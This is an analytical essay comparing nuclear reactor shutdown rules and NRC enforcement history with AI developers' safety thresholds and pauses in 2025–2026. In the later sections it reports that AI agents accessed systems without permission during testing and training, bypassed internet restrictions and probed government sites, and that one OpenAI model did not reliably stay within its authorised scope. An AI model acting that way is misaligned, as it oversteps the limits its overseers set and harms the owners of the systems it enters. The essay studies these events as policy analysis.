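Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even when it is shut down. If the outside power supply fails, diesel generators take over. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, uses the specifications for these generators as an example. A plant might run indefinitely with two or more working, for only seven days with one, and for no more than 12 hours with none.

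Real specifications are more complicated. At one plant whose limits the NRC has published, an operator that loses a diesel generator has seven days to repair it. Within the first 24 hours, the operator must also either establish that the other generator does not have the same fault or test it. A further 14-day limit runs from when the plant first fell short of the condition, so the operator cannot keep the reactor running through a series of overlapping repairs.

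The deadlines are much shorter when more equipment fails. Under the specifications for Unit 1 of the Hatch plant, also published by the NRC, the operator has 12 hours to restore either an outside power line or a generator if one of each is out of service. If two or more of the unit's generators are out, it has two hours to restore all but one. An operator that misses such a deadline has another 12 hours to stop the chain reaction. If a second generator failed at noon and neither was repaired by 2 p.m., the reactor would have to stop by 2 a.m.

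Stopping the chain reaction may not be enough, because the cooling water stays hot and under pressure. At another plant, according to specifications in the NRC's files, an operator with two failed pumps in the emergency water system has 72 hours to restore one of them. If it can't, it must reach hot shutdown within 12 hours and cold shutdown within 24 more. The plant could take up to four and a half days after the failure to reach cold shutdown.

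The NRC has explained that limiting conditions preserve the "single failure criterion", the principle that a safety system should still work if any one part fails. A plant with a broken generator may have lost that protection, and the deadline limits how long it may run without it. Lochbaum shows how the deadlines reflect the importance of the equipment, using the accumulators at a common type of reactor. These are four tanks that push water into the reactor if a pipe breaks. Three could cool the fuel, but the plant needs four because the analysis assumes that one tank's water would escape through the broken pipe. If the water in one tank has the wrong concentration of boron, which suppresses the chain reaction, the operator has 72 hours to correct it. For any other fault in one tank, the operator has 24 hours to repair it and six more to shut down if it isn't fixed. If two tanks are unavailable,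 the operator must shut down within seven hours.

Even these figures can change. The plant with the seven-day limit had a temporary note allowing 14 days when a generator was out of service only because its fuel tank was being cleaned.

### How firmly the deadlines hold

It is hard to establish how often limiting conditions force reactors to stop. The closest figures come from *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). American reactors averaged 6.0 unplanned shutdowns each in 1985 and, on preliminary data, 5.1 in 1986, or roughly 500 a year across about a hundred reactors. Unplanned shutdowns were therefore routine, but GAO did not separate shutdowns forced by repair deadlines from automatic trips and breakdowns.

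The NRC can also let an operator miss a deadline. When a reactor is about to breach a specification, the operator can ask for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the requirement for a limited time. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, a document hostile to the agency, complains that the NRC usually accepts breaches of its requirements without structured analysis, but it treats these notices as an exception.

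There is a safety argument for such waivers, because stopping a reactor can itself disturb the plant while some of its emergency equipment is broken. In *Issue 59*, NRC staff compared two responses to the failure of a safety system. Shutting down might interrupt the supply of feedwater, which carries away the reactor's heat, while continuing to run meant accepting the chance that the supply would fail anyway. In the staff's data, reactors lost feedwater about 0.58 times a year, which is about a 1.1 per cent chance in any given week (0.58 × 7 ÷ 365). By this simplified comparison, running for another week would be safer if a shutdown had more than a 1.1 per cent chance of interrupting the supply. The staff noted that their results depended on the probability that a shutdown would do so.

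Lasting changes require a licence amendment. An industry group, the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), drafts changes that many plants can adopt. TSTF (2009) submitted proposals about the state a reactor must reach after a required shutdown, and TSTF (2022) proposed dropping the requirement that diesel generators start automatically while a reactor is shut down. In *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2017), the NRC adopted another TSTF text as amendments 317 and 320 to the two reactors' licences.

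The industry helps to write and revise its own triggers, but it cannot change them alone. An operator whose repair is running late on the sixth day can ask the NRC for more time. Unlike the board of the invented developer Tarn, its directors cannot vote themselves more time. If the operator keeps the reactor running past the deadline without permission, it breaches its licence, and since 1980 the NRC has been able to fine it up to $100,000 a day for each violation. Proposals to license AI training would give a regulator similar power over developers.

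When a reactor shuts down under a limiting condition, the operator is normally bound by a limit it proposed itself. It would rather be selling electricity, but it has to wait until the equipment works. This is closer to the pause triggers in AI safety frameworks than the 1974 moratorium or the flu researchers' pause, because the operator agrees in advance, in numerical terms, to stop if a particular safeguard is missing.

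But a deadline starts only when somebody notices the fault. In 1982 the owner of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina found that managers had not carried out required tests of instruments, pumps and valves. An NRC official told GAO that some of the violations had existed since the plant's two reactors began operating, about eight and six years earlier, and neither the owner nor the NRC had detected them. At Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, the owner knowingly ran the reactor above its authorised temperature until 1981. The NRC keeps at least one full-time inspector at each plant, but one inspector told GAO that he could not possibly determine whether his plant complied with all its specifications.

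### The shutdown orders of 1979 and 1987

On 13 March 1979, about two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in the calculations meant to show that they could withstand an earthquake. The order did not come from a rule the operators had written, and nothing in their plants had visibly broken. According to the catalogue entry for a summary of the case (NRC, 2024), the agency acted to speed the reactors' return to operation. The catalogue also shows that, in reply to a letter sent six days after the orders, officials said they preferred an expedited and disciplined review that would let the plants run again without threatening the public.

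*Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, calls the shutdown order against that Pennsylvania plant the first and only one the NRC had ever issued. The five orders of 1979 show that this is wrong. GAO counted five operating plants shut by order in the 25 years to August 1987, four in 1979 and then Peach Bottom.

GAO counted four cases in 1979, while the NRC's records list five reactors, probably because two of the reactors shared a site. GAO also counted Peach Bottom, shut down in 1987, as one plant although it had two reactors. The best count is therefore seven reactors, five in 1979 and two in 1987. Peach Bottom was the only one of GAO's five cases in which the NRC acted because of how people ran the plant.

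The small number of shutdown orders is a poor measure of the NRC's influence, because the agency prefers to get agreement first. An NRC official told GAO that after finding a serious violation, the agency talks to the company. If the company refuses to correct the problem, the NRC can issue a "show cause" order, which requires the company to explain why the plant should keep running. Some companies shut down at that point and never received a formal shutdown order. The NRC also wrote between 150 and 200 letters from 1981 to early 1987 confirming steps that operators had agreed to take, but issued only 16 enforcement orders in fiscal years 1981 to 1986. GAO reported that some of these orders required a company to stop operating until it made improvements, yet its count of plants shut by order includes none from those years, so the total of seven reactors may be too low.

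### Two years at Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Peach Bottom. Acting on a tip, it had found that night-shift operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. One reactor was already down for refuelling, and the company had 36 hours to bring the other to a cold shutdown.

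The NRC had seen signs of trouble earlier. In June 1985 an inspector saw an operator at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had been pretending to be asleep to fool the inspector. The NRC met with the company about the incident but let the plant keep running. A year later it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors.

In a telephone call, the company's lawyer passed on a third-hand claim that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector. Gutierrez (1987), an NRC lawyer, recorded the call in a memo, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, and reported the claim to his superiors. The memo does not establish whether the claim was true.

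Thomas Murley, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, explained the order to members of Congress from Maryland in testimony that the agency released with Gutierrez's memo. Sleeping on duty was pervasive, and shift supervisors and managers knew about it. The company's quality assurance staff, who were supposed to be independent, had neither identified nor resolved it. The NRC therefore concluded that continued operation was an immediate threat to public health and safety.

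The order required the company to keep both reactors cold until further notice and to submit a detailed plan, with a schedule, for approval by the NRC's regional administrator. It did not set criteria for approving the plan.

The company produced its first plan in August 1987. NRC staff found no clear connection between the problems identified in the order, the company's account of their causes, and its proposed remedies. The plan also did not acknowledge that senior management had not recognised what was happening. The company produced a revised corporate plan in November, and it replaced the plant's entire chain of operations managers. The NRC held public meetings and set up a special panel. By October 1988, NRC staff had assessed the company's plan in the *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

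In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, with another abstaining because he had once sat on the company's board. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that 33 operators had slept or neglected their duties. Of the 39 people then working in the control room, 24 had been there before the shutdown. All 24 had retrained, and the company had replaced the high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

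The shutdown lasted two years and cost about $250 million, including replacement electricity, changes to the plant and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest the NRC had ever imposed, but it was a small part of the total. By early 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert, Pennsylvania's utility regulator had also ordered the company to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant could restart.

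The order kept the company's plant shut down until the NRC was satisfied. It did not bind the NRC itself, which had no reactor to shut down, and the company wrote only the plan for ending the shutdown. But the rejection of the first plan is good evidence that the NRC was not merely letting time pass before allowing a restart.

### What the industry's institute could do

Reactor operators already regulated themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities fund. INPO evaluates plants and tries to make them safer and more reliable. In December 1984, more than two years before the NRC's order, its evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom and described the problems as longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology*.

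INPO could report its findings to the company and press for improvement, but it had no legal power to shut the plant, and the reactors kept running. At Pilgrim, too, INPO reported many longstanding management problems while the plant continued to operate.

INPO's influence was more visible after the NRC had acted. Its president, Zack Pate, wrote that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and that its operators' conduct reflected a major breakdown in management. Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin, resigned in February 1988 after this unusually critical report came out. By then the plant had been closed for ten months, which had reportedly cost the company $58 million, so INPO's criticism was not the only possible reason for his resignation.

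The episode suggests that INPO could damage a reputation and perhaps force out an executive, but there is no sign that it could make this operator stop before the regulator did. The utilities that paid for INPO could have given it stronger powers, for example by agreeing by contract to shut any plant that failed an evaluation, so a critic might say that INPO's failure was its own fault. Even with such a contract, a company that refused to shut down would still have held a valid NRC licence to operate, and INPO would have had to persuade it or go to court.

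### Five plants without a shutdown order

GAO's 1987 review examined five other plants that had run for years with serious safety problems the NRC knew about. The NRC did not order any of them to shut down.

| Plant | What the NRC knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | Since 1979, that the emergency feedwater system had a dangerous design weakness | Multiple equipment failures in June 1985; shut until December 1986 |
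| Rancho Seco, California | Since about 1979, that a control system was vulnerable to losing power | Power loss in December 1985; still shut in May 1987 |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | Repeated violations and weak management | Owner shut the plant in April 1986 |
| Brunswick, North Carolina | Low ratings from 1980; missed safety tests found in 1982 | NRC ordered improvements in December 1982 |
| Browns Ferry, Alabama | About 650 violations from 1981 to 1984 | Owner shut the plant |

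In 1979 the NRC recommended a third pump at Davis-Besse to give the plant a reliable supply of water in an emergency. It gave the owner time to analyse alternatives, and the owner agreed to the pump only in 1984. In June 1985, before the pump was installed, the plant lost its main and emergency feedwater supplies. The NRC later admitted to a House subcommittee that it had waited too long. At Browns Ferry, NRC officials met the owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, 13 times in one review period to discuss its failings.

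The NRC could still prevent a company from restarting a troubled reactor that the company had shut down itself. In July 1988 it listed seven reactors that needed its authorisation to operate again. Only the two at Peach Bottom had shut down under an order. The others were Pilgrim and four Tennessee Valley Authority reactors, three at Browns Ferry and one at Sequoyah.

GAO argued that the NRC's decisions looked inconsistent because the agency had no guidelines on when a plant was dangerous enough to shut. After the earthquake orders of 1979, the NRC had found similar concerns at other plants but let them run. At a hearing in May 1986, the House subcommittee asked the five commissioners to define "undue risk", the legal ground for a shutdown. James Asselstine thought the NRC should have shut Davis-Besse before the 1985 failures. Lando Zech knew of no incident anywhere in 1985 that amounted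 to undue risk. Frederick Bernthal would not have acted until a plant began to have a series of failures. Nunzio Palladino, then chairman, thought plants had the equipment, staff and procedures to cope. Thomas Roberts gave no answer.

The NRC's research director replied that there could be no "cookbook" for shutdowns. He said each licence already contained specific criteria, and the agency had to judge departures from them case by case. GAO agreed that the final decision had to depend on the individual plant but wanted guidelines that would warn operators what kinds of problems could lead to a shutdown. GAO's position seems better. A precise rule about sleeping operators might miss the next management failure, but a published standard would at least have let outsiders ask why Peach Bottom could run in 1985 but not in 1987.

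There was a similar gap in the criteria for restarting a reactor. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found that the NRC's handling of the Peach Bottom restart appeared reasonable, with inspections, independent reviews and nine meetings open to public comment, but that no criteria had required these steps. GAO recommended at least four requirements: approval of the company's plan, inspections to confirm the company had carried it out, an independent review of the NRC's own actions, and public participation. According to GAO, the NRC adopted guidelines on 23 March 1990 that contained all four.

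### The order the NRC did not issue

In February 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in some tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel. Some cracks ran partway round a tube, and if one went far enough, pressure could eject the tube and open a hole in the vessel. That August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect these tubes thoroughly by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002, because inspection required a shutdown.

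By November, NRC staff had prepared a shutdown order, which Travers (2001) sent to the commissioners for information in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. The other six reactors by the same manufacturer had all been inspected recently, and all six had cracked and leaking tubes. At Davis-Besse, remote cameras had shown 65 of the 69 tubes in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, and nobody had ever properly examined four of them.

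Davis-Besse's technical specifications also required the operator to shut down the reactor if there was any leak through its pressure boundary, however small. The staff thought it "highly probable" that the plant was already leaking and therefore breaking its licence, but nobody could confirm a leak while the reactor was running.

Leaks at Oconee had been as small as a gallon a year, far too little for ordinary instruments to detect. Davis-Besse's separate limit on leaks from unknown sources was one gallon a minute, and FirstEnergy later estimated that the worst tube had leaked at 0.025 gallons a minute. Between inspections, the plant had no reliable way to enforce the prohibition on any leak at all.

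GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes this as a "Catch-22" because the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to shut the plant, but could get that proof only by shutting it. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that if the agency demanded irrefutable proof in every case, it would probably never issue a shutdown order. NRC staff tried to avoid this problem by basing their draft order on a "potentially hazardous condition" instead of a proven violation.

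Lacking guidance on shutdowns, they borrowed a procedure for judging requests to amend licences. It had five principles:

1. The plant meets current regulations.
2. It keeps several independent layers of protection.
3. It maintains adequate safety margins.
4. Any increase in the risk of damage to the reactor core is small.
5. The operator monitors the assumptions behind the risk estimate.

The draft order found that Davis-Besse met only the first, because it had done the inspections the regulations required, although those inspections could not reliably find the cracks. By FirstEnergy's figures, there was about a 1 in 370 chance of core damage if a tube failed and caused a medium-sized leak.

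Under the draft, the plant would have had to shut down by 31 December and stay cold until NRC staff accepted the results of a full inspection. FirstEnergy could have asked for a hearing, but the request alone would not have suspended the order. The NRC official who issued the order could also have relaxed its terms if the company showed good cause. On paper, the draft set clear conditions for stopping and restarting the plant and put a regulator in charge of both.

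At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if necessary, and bring the refuelling forward to 16 February 2002. The NRC accepted within days. Some staff remained concerned, but none told managers that the cracking was probably bad enough to eject a tube.

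The plant shut in February as agreed. On 7 March workers discovered that leaking boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the chain reaction, had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the vessel's six-inch steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The lining was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure. The plant did not restart until March 2004.

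The compromise let the reactor run for 47 days past the shutdown date in the draft order, with only the thin lining across the hole, even though staff already had strong grounds to think the reactor was leaking. The compromise did not cause the hole, which had probably been growing for years, and neither the NRC nor FirstEnergy knew it was there.

GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC had not documented how the plant came to meet the principles it had earlier failed to meet. The NRC gave no rationale for more than a year. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even the NRC's own estimate was above the level it generally accepted. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced account of the agency's actions.

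GAO again recommended guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, 17 years after it first did so, and the NRC disagreed. The NRC had written rules for restarting a reactor in 1990, but shutting one down still depended on case-by-case judgement when the danger fell outside the technical specifications or when, as at Davis-Besse, the operator could not see that it had breached them.

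## Have AI developers halted when their own triggers were met?

AI developers have no regulator like the NRC, which has resident inspectors and can keep a plant closed, so outsiders learn about developers' halts mostly from the companies themselves. Between May 2025 and the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that a model had reached, or might have reached, one of their capability thresholds. Both also stopped training, testing or releasing models, but mostly for reasons other than reaching a threshold.

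### Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards that were ready

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its tests showed that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not know whether the model was dangerous but could not rule it out. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards, which no earlier Claude model had needed. These included stronger security, systems that detect and refuse requests for help with weapons, and defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

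The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not halt. Its policy also required it to confirm that the model did not need still stronger protection, and it announced that it had ruled this out. Earlier that month, while the company was finishing the safeguards, Kaplan had told TIME that "we really don't want to impact customers". Claude was then bringing in more than $2 billion a year. Christiano had hoped in 2023 that the prospect of a blocked release would give a company an urgent reason to build its safeguards in time, and Opus 4 is the best evidence that this can happen.

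Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to keep out, which weakens the evidence from this first use of the trigger. Anthropic's reason for the change was defensible, and nobody has shown that Opus 4 would have failed the older standard. But the episode can't show what Anthropic would have done if it had been unable to meet that standard.

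Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including its warning tests, before training an ASL-3 model, but it dropped that promise. Keeping it would have meant writing the tests first or delaying training. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy in force in May 2025 had capability thresholds for the next level but not the detailed tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 revision. According to Obsolete, the main version history on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal, which appeared only in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

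One of the safeguards also had a gap. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months with the filters against biological weapons switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this the most serious disclosure in the company's August risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and when it did, it raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Contractors are a smaller danger than the general public, but if the ASL-3 safeguards had to cover them, Anthropic unknowingly fell short of its own conditions for most of a year, much as the owner of the Brunswick reactors did when it missed safety tests.

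OpenAI similarly passed a threshold in February 2026. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cyberattacks and launched it under that classification, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt further development of models at its higher level, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its unreleased flagship model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

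No other AI halt matches a pause trigger as closely as this one. OpenAI had written the condition sixteen months earlier, it stopped work on the model that seemed to meet it, and work could restart once it satisfied the new controls. OpenAI also acted earlier than it strictly had to, while it was still in doubt, and did not formally place Astra at the Critical level until 1 September.

In another respect, OpenAI did less than its framework seemed to require. "Halt further development" suggests that all development stops, but OpenAI let work continue if it already met the strengthened controls. The company could answer that these controls were the safeguards it had promised to specify, so compliant work no longer fell under the halt. That is a fair reading if the controls were good enough for a Critical model, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

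The pause lasted less than four weeks, because OpenAI began giving selected customers access to Astra on 3 September. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). By OpenAI's account, the halt was author-binding for part of the work, meaning that the company stopped something it was already doing and waited until its own condition was met. How much work stopped, and for how many days, is unclear. On 18 August, midway between the first warning and the formal finding, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). If the rewrite changed what counted as adequate protection for a Critical model, OpenAI would have been revising its trigger while it applied.

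### Halts after incidents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies disclosed that AI agents had accessed systems without permission during tests or training, including, in some cases, other organisations' computers. Several halts followed.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. These dates overlap with the halt on Astra, so it is hard to tell what OpenAI stopped because of the threshold and what it stopped because of the incidents.

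Reports of OpenAI's next pause give different dates and causes. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to an incident in a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents during the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours before. The accounts are compatible. OpenAI stopped the affected run after the September incident, and by 25 September it had extended the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Some newspapers did not report this until the 27th. Training resumed on 1 October.

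OpenAI had said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. But it wrote this condition when the halt began, and the test was its own confidence. Six days is a short time to build new safeguards. OpenAI may have had them nearly ready, or it may have required little of them, and its announcement is consistent with either.

The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). Headlines accompanying the Swedish news site Techkoll's article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) date the launch of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra,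 to 17 November, about seven weeks after the Reuters report. The launch date doesn't show whether the new model had overcome the old one's problem.

Anthropic's halt came between OpenAI's two. On 31 August it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external evaluations of its models' cyberattack abilities. It had also paused some higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had also delayed a launch in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

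None of these halts appears to have been triggered by a condition in a safety framework. The frameworks tie safeguards mainly to a model's capabilities, whereas these companies stopped because of something their models had done or because their own controls had failed. In this respect the halts resemble the White House's 2014 funding pause, which followed laboratory accidents.

The halts still set the companies back. OpenAI gave up training time on its best models while competing with other developers, though no regulator had ordered it to. A critic of pause triggers could reasonably conclude that the incidents influenced OpenAI more than its written promises did. A defender could reply that OpenAI had already accepted in its framework that some dangers justify stopping, which made it easier to stop for a danger the framework didn't list. The timing of the halts supports the critic more than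 the defender, but it can't rule out that the framework had some influence.

### How close was Anthropic to doubling its pace?

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is harder to assess than a test score. It depends on whether automation is helping to double the pace of progress, so the company has to estimate both how fast its models are improving and how fast they would have improved without AI.

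METR had doubted Anthropic's estimates before. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covered the company's models up to 15 July. It listed an "updated threshold" for automated research among the changes since February. Anthropic judged its models against this new definition, which had taken effect on 8 July, a week before the assessment closed. It again rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is, because the models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests.

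In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this text with the unredacted version, which METR read and in which Anthropic was less sure. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the unredacted version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

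In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold", without concluding that they had. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article bylined to Zinner and a bot, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet reached the threshold in July. METR's complaint was mainly about candour. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

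A longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out the same day. METR's staff had worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, where they used internal test scores and data on training and interviewed researchers. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access to their models.

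METR's main evidence was the scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated an overall speed-up of about two times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, but these estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity gains.

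In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez gives METR's best guess that Anthropic's own use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. By a rough calculation, that leaves it in doubt whether the pace had doubled in the policy's sense, even in October. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The actual pace would then be about 1.7 times that (2 ÷ 1.2), short of the policy's threshold of twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought on reading it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and finds the result unsurprising. Informed people could reach either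 answer from the same figures, depending on how they define the pace without AI.

Readers cannot settle the question for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

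His second reason deserves some weight, since a full account of what speeds up AI research would help the rivals Anthropic says it fears. But it is a better reason to hide the methods than to hide the size of their effect. Anthropic had been less restrictive with a review of another part of the August report, on the risk that its models might act against its wishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed its text but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal report, so they had less sensitive information to reveal.

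### The threshold met by expectation

Anthropic stated in the documents for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces this statement through three versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the determination on anything it had observed in current models.

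A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical document released with the model, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Zinner defends counting expected doublings by arguing that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished.

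The test relies on a forecast, which outsiders can check even less easily than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models.

On 12 November Zinner could find no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The news reached a wider public on 18 November, when the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its scaling policy. Techkoll relayed the report in an article that an AI system wrote and an editor reviews. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after an offering that raised $81 billion. US law allows investors to sue over material facts missing from a prospectus, which may be why the finding appeared there first. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute,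 which campaigns against the race to build self-improving AI, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to investors as their competitive advantage. An investor may read Anthropic's disclosure that it met the threshold as a risk or as a selling point.

The activated part consisted of the measures that Anthropic planned to have in place at the threshold:

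- It would keep records of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems.
- It would pursue ambitious research into security.
- It would assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and partly with adversarial tests.
- It would find jailbreaks in its own systems better than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them, put together.

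Anthropic had finished the last of these before the determination. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic had built an automated system for attacking the company's defences and compared the results with bug bounties that ran from April to September. The others were continuing programmes whose progress the company was to describe in its risk reports.

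None of these measures required Anthropic to stop anything. The only duties to delay were the two in the appendix on competitors. The determination of 10 November probably brought Anthropic within their scope, because they rest on the same threshold. But the first duty applied only if Anthropic also had a secure lead, and the second only if every relevant competitor had strong safeguards. The best evidence against a secure lead comes from Anthropic's chief executive. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei wrote that month that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. OpenAI's pauses that autumn are hard to reconcile with the second condition.

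Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that a laboratory whose model technically crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way would change the threshold or find some way to ignore the event. Anthropic did neither in November. It declared the threshold met even though its own staff were unsure and the announcement was likely to draw criticism just before the share sale. But the company had rewritten the definition in July, and by February it had already removed most of what crossing a threshold could force it to do. Being candid was easier because crossing the threshold did not require the company to stop anything.

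### The delay from November to January

The precautionary delay Amodei announced on 30 November postponed pre-training of Anthropic's next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes his reason, to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Amodei wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

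The company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved, many of them from the teams that make its models more capable. According to Mathur, it had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading companies are so close together.

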